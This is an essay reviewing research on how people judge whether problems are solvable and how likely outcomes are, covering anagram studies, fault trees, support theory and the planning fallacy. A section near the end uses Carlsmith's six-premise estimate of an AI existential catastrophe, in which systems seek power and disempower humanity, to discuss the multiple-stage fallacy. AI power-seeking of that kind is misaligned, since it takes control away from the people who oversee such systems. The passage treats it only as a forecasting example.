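Lauterman and Ackerman repeated the experiment with word puzzles, analysing the answers of 90 students. Each puzzle consists of three words, and the solver looks for a fourth that forms a compound or phrase with each of them. For "pine", "crab" and "sauce", the answer is "apple". The unsolvable puzzles were random sets of three words. Students had two seconds to judge whether each puzzle could be solved.

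People were more likely to call a puzzle solvable if its words were common in everyday language, even though such puzzles were harder to solve. A common word goes with more other words, so there are more candidates to check. Familiarity is a different cue from precedent, since a puzzle made of familiar words need not resemble any puzzle that someone has solved.

Anagrams can mislead in a similar way. In Ackerman and Thompson's example, HIWEN and HNWEI both rearrange to "whine". People judge pronounceable anagrams like HIWEN to be easier, but they are harder to solve. In another experiment, Reber and colleagues replaced the numbers in sums with patterns of dots, and people were more likely to accept a sum as correct if the dots were symmetrical.

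The usual explanation for these judgements is fluency, or how easily the mind processes what it sees. People take ease of processing as a sign that things will go well, often without knowing where the feeling of ease came from. If response time measures fluency well, fluency cannot fully explain the judgements, because nameability and word familiarity still predicted them after Lauterman and Ackerman controlled for response time.

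These cues can be useful. Intact matrices with nameable figures were easier to solve, with a correlation of 0.66. Nameability misled people about solvability only because the researchers had made it equally common in intact and scrambled matrices. Outside a laboratory, where nobody has scrambled the problems, a problem that looks easy may well be one the solver can do. People may also have been responding to some other visible feature of easy matrices rather than to nameability, since most of the effect of nameability disappeared when the researchers added the difficulty of the original matrix to their analysis.

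Quick judgements of the word puzzles did not predict how long people later spent on them, whether they decided a puzzle was solvable, or how confident they were. A first impression can guide later effort on some tasks, such as the matrices, but not on all.

### Recognising a solvable anagram and solving it

People may solve some short puzzles while they are supposed to be judging whether they can be solved. In the doctoral thesis *Judgements of Solvability*, Burton (2022) therefore let people answer "solvable", "not solvable" or "already solved". In the first experiment, 100 people saw 40 five-letter anagrams that made a word, such as DSTMI for "midst", and 40 that did not, such as ZEREB. They saw each anagram for 16 seconds in the first block, and for 8, 4 and 2 seconds in later blocks.

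People judged 73% of the solvable anagrams and 24% of the unsolvable ones to be solvable, if "already solved" counts as a judgement that an anagram was solvable. Much of this success came from solving the anagrams. Across the experiments, people reported having already solved 22% to 48% of the solvable ones, even when they saw them for only two seconds. When those answers are excluded, people could still usually tell solvable anagrams from unsolvable ones, but less well. Excluding them may be too strict, because a person who solved an anagram quickly may first have had a correct hunch that it was solvable.

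People then had 45 seconds to solve each of the solvable anagrams. They were no more likely to solve the ones they had called solvable than the ones they had called unsolvable. A second experiment with 182 people gave the same result. But people in both experiments knew by then that every anagram had an answer, so they may have worked equally hard on all of them.

Burton's third experiment, with 297 people, included unsolvable anagrams and set no time limit. This time people solved more of the anagrams they had called solvable than of those they had called not solvable. However, the answer "solvable" was no more common among the anagrams they solved than among those they failed to solve. Both results can hold because people could also answer "already solved", and they were more likely to solve those anagrams than the ones they called solvable. In a fourth experiment, "solvable" did predict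 success when people tried each anagram immediately after judging it. They may have tried harder because they had just said it could be solved.

A hunch that an anagram contains a word can therefore be right without helping to predict whether the person will find it. Whether a method exists and whether someone finds it in time are the first two factors in the probability of reaching a goal. With the matrices, by contrast, first impressions followed the difficulty of the original at least as closely as they followed solvability. What people learn from a glance seems to depend on the kind of puzzle.

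People also took longer to dismiss an unsolvable anagram if they had earlier thought it was solvable. Practising with longer viewing times did not make later hunches about solvability more accurate. People with a more reflective style of thinking solved more anagrams during the judging phase, but their hunches about the anagrams they had not solved were no better than other people's.

### Feeling close to a solution

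People who are partway through a problem can also judge whether they are making progress. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe had people repeatedly rate how close they felt to a solution as they worked. On problems solved in steps, such as algebra, the ratings rose gradually. On insight problems, where the solver has to see the problem in a new way, the ratings rose little until people found the answer, then jumped.

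The solver's thinking may be more gradual than it feels. Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, describe the evidence for a sudden change in how solvers represent the problem as inconclusive, partly because many measures rely on the solvers' own reports. But a solver deciding whether to continue can judge only by her sense of progress. If she feels no progress after half an hour of algebra, that is some evidence that she is far from the answer. It is much weaker evidence on an insight problem, because she would probably feel the same a minute before solving it.

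Confidence in an answer can also mislead someone who is deciding whether a long effort has succeeded. Ackerman and Thompson report that people lower their standards as time passes. Early on they answer only if they are fairly sure, but later they will answer with as little as 20% confidence, even when they could say "I don't know".

### Deciding when to stop

Payne and Duggan (2011), in *Giving up problem solving*, studied how long people keep working on a problem that has no solution. They used water-jar problems, in which the solver pours water between jars of different sizes to reach target amounts. They truthfully told people how likely a problem was to be solvable, but gave them unsolvable ones. In three experiments, people persisted longer when the stated probability was higher and when the jars allowed more distinct arrangements of water.

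Both effects are sensible. A person who expects most problems to have a solution should need more failures to change her mind. Someone who has reached nine arrangements has nearly finished searching a problem that has only ten, but has barely begun one that has a thousand. Payne and Duggan conclude that people decide when to give up from the same estimates of success and effort that they use to choose their next move.

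People can also be slow to give up on a problem that can't be solved. *Conditions under which college students cease learning* describes students who kept working on a learning problem in which no feature of the items consistently earned a reward. Failing at it first did not make them abandon it sooner, possibly because half their trials still brought positive feedback, which could have looked like progress.

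People who give up more often are not necessarily less able or less confident. In *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering*, a study of people taking cognitive tests, skipping more questions was weakly correlated with higher cognitive ability and not significantly related to confidence. The correlation with ability fits the idea that some people skip questions to avoid making mistakes.

Lucas and Nordgren (2015) studied the opposite error, stopping too soon, and found that people underestimate how much persistence improves their own creative performance. This is compatible with the evidence that people waste time on unsolvable puzzles, because the tasks differ. Someone thinking of uses for a brick can nearly always come up with another, so continuing has some benefit, whereas someone working on a scrambled matrix gains nothing by continuing. A person who does not know which kind of task she has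 cannot tell from either finding whether to persist.

### Puzzles with a planted answer

Researchers can score judgements of solvability because they know which problems have solutions. They chose the word hidden in an anagram, or made a matrix impossible by moving its figures. Nobody knows whether a solution exists for a disease with no known cure or an unproved conjecture, so it may take decades to check a judgement that the cure or proof exists.

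People can also usually find a solution to these puzzles if one exists. In Burton's first two experiments, participants solved about three-quarters of the solvable anagrams in under a minute each. Someone who correctly judged that an anagram contained a word could therefore expect to find it, unlike a mathematician who correctly judges that a conjecture has a proof.

The stated shares of solvable problems are harder to apply outside these experiments. Payne and Duggan could tell people the true probability that a problem was solvable because they chose the problems. A medical researcher doesn't know what share of currently untreatable diseases will turn out to be curable. She has to estimate it from past cases, and she and her colleagues may disagree about which cases count. If people hold on to a stated share after working on the problems themselves, as Lauterman and Ackerman's students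 did, an error in that estimate could persist despite a good deal of first-hand experience.

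## Imagined routes, unlisted routes and the probability of an outcome

A person who doesn't know what share of similar attempts have succeeded can try to imagine a way of reaching the goal, and judge the outcome likely if one comes to mind easily. This often works, but she may overestimate the chance that the imagined route will succeed and overlook other routes.

### Judging numbers by what comes to mind

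Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. Someone wondering whether a couple will divorce can recall similar couples or imagine ways this couple might separate. For a goal that nobody has reached, there may be little to recall, so people have to rely more on imagined examples.

People are good at judging how easily they could construct something. In one experiment, participants saw sets of nine letters and had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from each set in two minutes. Across the sixteen sets, the average estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of words people produced.

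But some things are easy to construct without being common. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 people how many different committees of a given size a group of ten could form. Choosing two people for a committee leaves out eight, so there must be as many committees of eight as of two:

C(10,2) = C(10,8) = (10 × 9) / 2 = 45

In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman report that people estimating how many committees can be formed from ten people gave median answers of 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The estimates fell as the committees got larger, even though committees of five are the most numerous, at 252. They suggest that small committees are easier to picture. Ten people divide into five separate pairs, whereas any two committees of eight share at least six members and are hard to tell apart. Another 178 people made the same mistake about a bus that stops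 at some of ten stations.

People underestimated every total except the one for committees of two. They seem to extrapolate from the first few cases, which give little idea of how fast combinations multiply. When students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, their median answer was 2,250. The median was 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Someone who thinks of three ways to reach a goal may likewise have little sense of how many others there are, although having many routes helps only if at least one of them works.

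### The simulation heuristic

Kahneman and Tversky (1981) extended the idea of construction in *The Simulation Heuristic*. They proposed that people answer some questions by running a mental model of the situation. People may let the model run to see what happens, or set a target and look for a path to it from the present. The easier the target is to reach in the model, the more readily they think it would come about in reality.

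In one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, two travellers share a car to the airport and arrive thirty minutes late for different flights. The first man's flight left on time, but the second man's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Both men had expected to miss their flights, and both did, but 96% of students said that the second man would be more upset. Kahneman and Tversky argue that this is because he can more easily imagine arriving five minutes earlier than the first man can imagine arriving half an hour earlier.

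People do not consider every possible change when they run such a model. In another study, students read about a man who died when a truck hit his car at a junction, and completed the thought "If only...". In the version where he had taken an unusual route home, 33 students changed the route. In the version where he had left work early but taken his usual route, only 8 did. Nobody mentioned that he would have survived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner. Kahneman and Tversky call a change "downhill" if it removes something surprising and "uphill" if it adds something surprising, and people strongly preferred downhill changes.

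On this account, a good scenario leads from the present to the target without any highly unlikely step. Kahneman and Tversky observed informally that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its least plausible step than on the number of steps. Adding steps can even make the target seem more likely if people had trouble seeing how to reach it without them.

They expected this way of judging to favour outcomes with one plausible scenario over outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. They also expected people to underrate outcomes that come about through slow, gradual change. They acknowledged a lack of research on these hypotheses.

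### What imagining an outcome does to its probability

Other psychologists tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group then thought its imagined winner had a better chance than the other group did. Explaining an event has a similar effect. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. People rated the event as more likely after explaining it, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

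The participants had learned nothing new about the election or the patient, so just imagining a route had changed their estimates. Imagining can also affect the outcome. Larry Gregory and colleagues asked some American householders to imagine using cable television and gave others ordinary information about it. Those who imagined using it thought they were more likely to want the service, and they were more than twice as likely to subscribe when a company later offered it. Their higher estimates may therefore have been partly right.

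If people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine it, struggling to imagine one should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested this in 1985 by telling students that an illness, which the researchers had invented, was spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, trying to imagine the illness made it seem less likely.

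The students being compared knew of the same symptoms, so the reversal cannot be due to an inflamed liver sounding rarer than a headache. The reversal implies that asking a sceptic to picture how a goal could be reached may make her more sceptical, whatever the goal's real chances. Her difficulty is sometimes informative, because an expert learns more than a layperson does from being unable to think of any route.

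### A named route is never likelier than some route

These experiments show that people's estimates change, but not that any particular estimate is wrong. Psychologists can detect mistakes by using the rule that achieving a goal by any available method is at least as likely as achieving it by one specified method. A person who rates a goal as less likely than one of the routes to it has made a mistake, even if nobody knows how likely the goal is.

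In 1982, professional forecasters made this mistake as a group. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. Both groups gave low estimates. The first question covered a suspension for any reason, but the average for the second was about three times as high because the invasion gave forecasters a way to picture the break.

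### Fault trees and the catch-all

Consistency also requires that if someone removes a route from a list, its probability moves to the catch-all category, "some other way", which covers every unlisted route. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people make this adjustment.

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to organise the ways a system can fail. The researchers' tree showed why a car might not start. It had six branches for specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many failures in every hundred belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version without three of the specific branches.

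| Branches removed | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61% | 23% |

The "correct" shares are the sum of what students with the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". In both pruned trees, most of the missing branches' probability went to the branches that remained. Experienced mechanics did better, but the probability they gave to "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have.

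The experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent with each other, but not which was closer to the truth, because nobody measured how often cars fail for each reason. The students with the full tree may also have overrated the listed causes just because they were listed.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and put, say, a faulty ignition under "other engine problems" (ambiguity). They may also trust that whoever drew the tree included the main causes (credibility). That trust would be reasonable for a mechanic's manual, but much less reasonable for a list of routes to a goal that nobody has reached, because nobody can write a complete list.

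In an experiment described in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the domain were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still did not adjust fully for the omissions.

### Support theory

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a support value s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that the person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is:

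P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Unpacking a description means replacing it with a list of the cases it covers, as when "homicide" becomes "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". On this theory, unpacking a description never lowers its support and usually raises it, because the list reminds people of cases or makes them more prominent. The judged probability of an outcome should therefore rise when someone lists the ways it could happen, and fall when someone lists alternative outcomes. Unpacking a task can also change how long people expect it to take.

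Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, measured how much people discount possibilities that are grouped into a catch-all. They told 115 people that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. People then judged the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but 108 of the 115 people gave totals above that. Doctors and options traders have made the same error in their own fields.

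The formula explains how this happens. Let w be the fraction of their support that the other three majors keep when a person thinks of them together as "not economics". If all four have equal support, the judged probability of economics is:

P = 1 / (1 + 3w)

With w = 1 this gives 25%, which is correct. With w = 0.5 it gives 40% for each of the four majors, a total of 160%. Koehler and colleagues also found that totals were higher when the course was typical of the social sciences, such as statistics, than when it was an unusual choice, such as modern physics. Evidence that fitted every major made each one seem more likely, although only one could be right.

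Some of this would be reasonable for routes to a goal, since several routes may work at once and good news about all of them can properly raise the chance of each. The error is judging each route against a vague "other ways" that has lost part of its support. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, attribute this loss to packing the alternatives together, so a forecaster could reduce it by spelling out the alternatives before giving a number. Asking for frequencies should also help, because according to *Support Theory* the totals are less inflated when people estimate how many cases in a group fall into each category.

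### When unpacking lowers the estimate

Unpacking does not always raise a judged probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, describe an earlier experiment in which students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

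To investigate this, researchers questioned 162 students in Britain and the United States. In one question, students read about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and judged how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. For other students, the wording included a typical pet to hate ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets").

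| Wording of the question | Mean judged probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
| Typical example | 57.3 |
| Untypical example | 44.6 |

The typical example made no clear difference, but the untypical one lowered the estimate by almost twelve points. Just having horses in mind was not enough to cause the drop. Students who memorised a list of words that included the untypical examples, then answered the question without an example, gave an average estimate of 55.0.

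Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support for the cases in a description when they should add it. This would also explain a result they cite about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious woman. "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second is true whenever the first is. People may add when thinking about frequencies and average when thinking about resemblance. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, also found judgements that erred in both directions, and propose a revised theory to allow for this.

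Advocates who want to persuade people that a goal is achievable should therefore be careful about which routes they mention. A far-fetched route adds slightly to the real probability of reaching the goal, but mentioning it next to a good one may make listeners think the goal is less likely.

### Seven steps or seven routes

A route usually has several steps, and all of them must succeed. A goal may have several routes, and one is enough. Suppose that a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and that a different goal has seven independent routes, each with a 10% chance:

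- All seven steps succeed: 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48
- At least one of the seven routes works: 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

The goal with seven poor routes is slightly more likely to succeed than the plan, though most people would probably rather have the plan. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that used bets with these probabilities. One was an even bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. But they preferred the even bet to one on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. In both cases, most people chose the bet they were less likely to win.

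The suggested explanation is anchoring, which means that people start from a number, here the 90% or the 10%, and adjust it too little towards the answer.

The evidence on steps is stronger than the evidence on routes because it also includes direct estimates of probability. The bets show which option people preferred, but with chances of 48%, 50% and 52%, choosing a worse option barely reduced their chance of winning. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985), people estimated the probability that three independent events would all happen, and they greatly overestimated it. Fewer than half consistently kept their answer at or below the probability of the least likely event, even though the probability of all three can't be higher than that.

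Whether people underestimate or overestimate the probability of an outcome also depends on how they reach their answer. People who start from a single route and adjust their estimate tend to end up too low, while those who judge each route separately, give each too much support and add them up tend to end up too high.

### Routes that fail together

The figure of 52% assumes that the routes are independent, which is rarely true of routes to the same goal. If Maisy cannot get into the building where her safe is, the drill, the locksmith and a call to the owner are all useless. In the table below, every route has a 10% chance of success, and only the dependence between routes changes. The last column applies the same pattern of dependence to the failures of the seven steps, each with a 10% chance of failing.

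| How the seven events are related | At least one route works | All seven steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 70% | 30% |
| They are independent | 52% | 48% |
| All need a condition that holds half the time; each then has a 20% chance | 40% | 60% |
| All need a condition that holds a fifth of the time; each then has a 50% chance | 20% | 80% |
| They all happen or none does | 10% | 90% |

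Compared with separate obstacles, a shared obstacle lowers the chance that at least one of several routes will work, but raises the chance that every step in a chain will. In the fourth row, the routes together have a 20% chance, and adding a hundred more that need the same condition would not raise it. Finding one route that avoids the obstacle would help far more. A forecaster judging a long list of routes therefore needs to ask what would make them all fail.

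### The dispute over multiplied stages

Forecasters disagree about whether these lessons support or undermine an influential estimate of the risk from AI. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI systems that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
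| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

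Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general problem with such estimates the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that almost any outcome will look unlikely if someone divides it into enough stages. People hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, and overlook ways of bypassing a stage. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each roughly 50%, and put his overall chance at about 2%. A candidate who survives the first stage is stronger than he seemed, so the later figures should have been higher. With 50% for the first stage and 80% for each of the other five, the answer would have been 16%. Trump won the nomination, but that alone does not show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things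 sometimes happen.

The experiments show that people overestimate chains when they judge the whole chain at once. This does not clearly count against Yudkowsky, because Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the separate steps. Multiplying removes that error but makes the result depend on the estimate for each step. If each of Carlsmith's first five figures were ten points higher and the last were 100%, the product would be about 13%. If all six were ten points lower, it would be under 2%. A modest lean in one direction therefore changes the result a lot, and support theory does not predict which way people will lean on yes-or-no questions like these.

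The complaint about bypassed stages is easier to check. A chain gives the probability of the outcome by the routes that pass through every stage, so the full probability is:

P(outcome) = P(outcome through the chain) + P(outcome by any other route)

Leaving out the second term sets the probability of the catch-all to zero, which is a more extreme version of the students' mistake with the pruned trees. The omission matters less when the stages are broad. Carlsmith's fourth premise covers any system that seeks power in this way, so it already includes many routes. A premise limited to one company or one design would leave out far more.

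A defender of the chain can reply that the second term has no natural limit, because a critic can always think of another route and give it 1%. A hundred such routes would reach 63% if they were independent. Support theory gives this reply some force, because people tend to overrate each possibility they are shown. But a new route adds only the chance that it succeeds where all the others fail, which may be close to zero if the routes share an obstacle. A critic who wants to raise the estimate by ten percentage points should be able to say which stage the new routes avoid and why they would work when the listed ones do not.

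The same arithmetic can make safety look unlikely. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that avoiding catastrophe requires many things to go right, and that failing at any of them could be enough for disaster. Suppose a forecaster lists six such requirements and gives each a 70% chance. Multiplying them gives about a 12% chance of safety. If she also accepts Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe, the two add up to only 17%. They should add up to 100%, because catastrophe by 2070 either happens or does not, so at least one of the estimates must have left out routes or used figures that are too low.

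## The planning fallacy and forecasts made without a plan

People who have a plan for reaching a goal usually expect to reach it sooner than they do. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, noticed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their own schedules, and named this the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) follows a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky in defining the fallacy as being confident that your own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late.

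Finishing later than predicted is not enough to show the planning fallacy, because the person must also have ignored a record of similar projects. Someone who has never written a book and expects to finish one in six months is probably wrong, but she has no such record to ignore. People judging a goal that nobody knows how to reach may instead be too pessimistic, possibly for the same reason that planners are too optimistic.

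### Thesis students and their predictions

Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. They also asked for a date assuming the best possible luck and a date assuming the worst.

| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
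| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average. That figure leaves out four who still had not submitted two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Still, students who expected to take longer than others usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

In a second study, students predicted when they would finish a piece of academic work and a task such as fixing a bicycle. They were 74% certain of meeting their predictions for the academic work but met only 37% of them. They were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their accuracy, so they were probably not just trying to look efficient. Across these studies and two later ones, tasks took about 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as people had predicted.

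### Setting one's own record aside

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing on Wednesday. Only 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about earlier projects.

When the researchers asked, most of the students could remember being late. But they tended to attribute their own lateness to temporary causes specific to that occasion, and a friend's lateness to more lasting ones. A student who was late because her computer broke has little reason to expect the same delay again, although something else may well go wrong.

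The next experiment tested whether reminding people of their record would help. Each of 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. A control group only predicted when they would finish. The "recall" group first described when they usually finished such assignments. The "relevant" group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that could happen. In a follow-up, other students acted as observers and predicted when members of the control group would finish.

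| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recall | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Relevant | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers of the control group | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Remembering the past made no clear difference to students' predictions. Students in the recall group had just said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, yet they predicted they would finish this assignment several days early. Only the students who had to connect their past record to the new assignment lost their optimism on average.

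However, their predictions were no more accurate. Some students now predicted too late a date, and their errors offset those of the students who were still too optimistic. The thesis students' worst-case dates were also no more accurate than their best guesses, missing the actual date by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best guesses.

Predictions based only on the students' past record would also have been wrong. They would have been too pessimistic, because the students finished this assignment much earlier than they said they usually finished such work. The students were right to expect to do better than usual, but they overestimated how much better. The experiment also cannot show that thinking about the past helped the relevant group, because those students had also imagined a less favourable scenario, which might have been enough on its own.

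### One scenario in which everything works

Kahneman and Tversky attribute the fallacy to taking the inside view. Their example is a building that will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high, for the same reason that a chain of seven fairly safe steps fails about half the time. Planners who add time for delays usually add too little, because they anchor on the date in the plan.

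Wishful thinking may contribute to underestimates, but Kahneman and Tversky say that people often underestimate time or cost even when they are penalized for it. Some of the delay also comes from how people work. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008) describes a tendency to leave most of the work until the end, and in Buehler and colleagues' second study, the students' finishing dates followed their deadlines much more closely than their predictions did. A student who plans to finish on Tuesday may correctly estimate how many hours the work will take but misjudge when she will start.

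In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people gave longer time estimates for tasks such as holiday shopping, getting ready for a date and formatting a document when they first listed the parts of the task. This is what we would expect if people leave things out of their plans. The effect was greater for tasks with many parts. Support theory would also predict longer estimates, since people give more weight to things that are spelled out. But a list of subtasks includes only the work that a person can foresee, so it helps more with forgotten steps than with unexpected obstacles.

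*Backward planning* cites studies that found this underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks. According to Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, business students were even more optimistic when they made predictions in groups. However, Pychyl, Morin and Salmon (2000), in *Procrastination and the Planning Fallacy*, found no overall optimism when they compared 32 students' study plans with logs of what the students did in the eight days before their exams. Thomas, in a thesis on how people estimate the length of tasks, found that people were more accurate if they had already done all or much of the same task, which suggests that people do use their experience when the match is obvious.

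Large projects have much bigger overruns. A Cato Institute article reports that nine out of ten of the largest projects cost more than planned, the Channel Tunnel by 80% and the Sydney Opera House by 1,400%. These figures are weaker evidence about psychology than the students' predictions, because a project's promoters may deliberately underestimate its cost to get it approved.

### Reference-class forecasting

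Since people rarely apply their record unprompted, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure that makes them do so. They illustrate it with a publisher who is forecasting the sales of a book:

1. Choose a class of similar cases, such as books on the same topic.
2. Find out how those cases turned out. In the example, they sold 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case itself, here 12,000 copies.
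4. Estimate how well such intuitions predict results. A publisher who can say which of two books will sell better 80% of the time scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the average accordingly: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If the publisher's intuitions were worthless, the score would be 0 and every forecast would be 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

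PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a simpler version that Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his colleagues later used for costs. They compare the predicted and actual costs of many past projects, and planners can then raise a new estimate by a percentage, called an uplift, based on that comparison. In data that Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published in 2002, the average cost overrun was 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads.

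Suppose a city expects a new rail line to cost £200 million, and ten comparable lines overran their budgets by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 90 and 140%. These figures are invented, but their average of 44.5% is close to the real average. Adding the average overrun raises the forecast to £289 million. If the city wants roughly an 80% chance of staying within its budget, it should use the overrun that eight of the ten lines did not exceed. That is 60%, which makes the budget £320 million, and the city can work this out without predicting what will go wrong.

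The result depends on the choice of class. If the ten projects had been roads, the uplift would probably have been much smaller, and a planner who wants a low figure can look for a class with small overruns. Measuring overruns as percentages helps, because projects that differ greatly in cost may still have similar percentage overruns. Anyone who applies an uplift also assumes that today's planners are as optimistic as those in the sample. If planners have already raised their estimates to allow for past overruns, the city will correct the same error twice.

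In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and says that such people are often much more accurate than the planners. Buehler and colleagues found that observers were less optimistic than the people doing the assignment, but their errors were no smaller. These observers were students with a page of information, though, and someone who had watched hundreds of similar projects might do better.

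The procedure needs past cases whose results are known. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found. An expert would have little or no such evidence and would have to rely on the details of the case. An uplift can correct an estimate based on a plan, but it does not provide a starting estimate when there is no plan.

### The route that people can see

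People without a plan may be too pessimistic for a similar reason. One hypothesis is that people judge a goal by the route they can see. Those who see a route imagine following it to the end, without allowing for obstacles they haven't thought of, while those who see none conclude that the goal is out of reach, even though there may be routes they haven't considered. The evidence for these two claims is not equally strong.

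Under the hypothesis, people who have a plan can still be too pessimistic about the goal. Suppose Maisy plans to persuade the owner of a safe to tell her the combination. That has a 30% chance of working, and other methods she has not thought of have a combined chance of 40%. If the two are independent, her chance of opening the safe is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. If she gives her plan a 50% chance and ignores other methods, she overestimates the plan but slightly underestimates her chance of opening the safe. If she has no plan, she may put her chance at 5% when it is really 40%. The thesis students could not have shown this pattern, because writing the thesis was the only way to submit one.

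Some of the evidence fits the hypothesis. The students in Sherman's experiment thought they were less likely to catch an illness after struggling to imagine it. Buehler and colleagues' observers, who were not planning the assignment, predicted a later date than the people who were. The observers who read a student's plans predicted 8.0 days on average, compared with 8.8 for those who read about the student's past assignments instead. This difference was in the expected direction, but it was small and could have been due to chance.

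The same experiment shows that seeing a plan is not the whole explanation. Observers who had read the students' plans still predicted later dates than the students who wrote them, and 59% of these observers mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of those students. An observer may look for weaknesses in a plan while its owner thinks about how to carry it out, and the owner may also want it to succeed. Every observer knew that the assignment could be done and was judging only when, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals that there may be no way to achieve.

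People can also be optimistic without a plan, as are the many adults who think a brain transplant is possible. In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope suggested why distance in time might matter. They found that when an activity is further in the future, people give more weight to how desirable it is and less to how feasible it is. For example, students cared relatively more about how interesting an assignment was when choosing one for the distant future, and about how difficult it was when choosing one for the near future.

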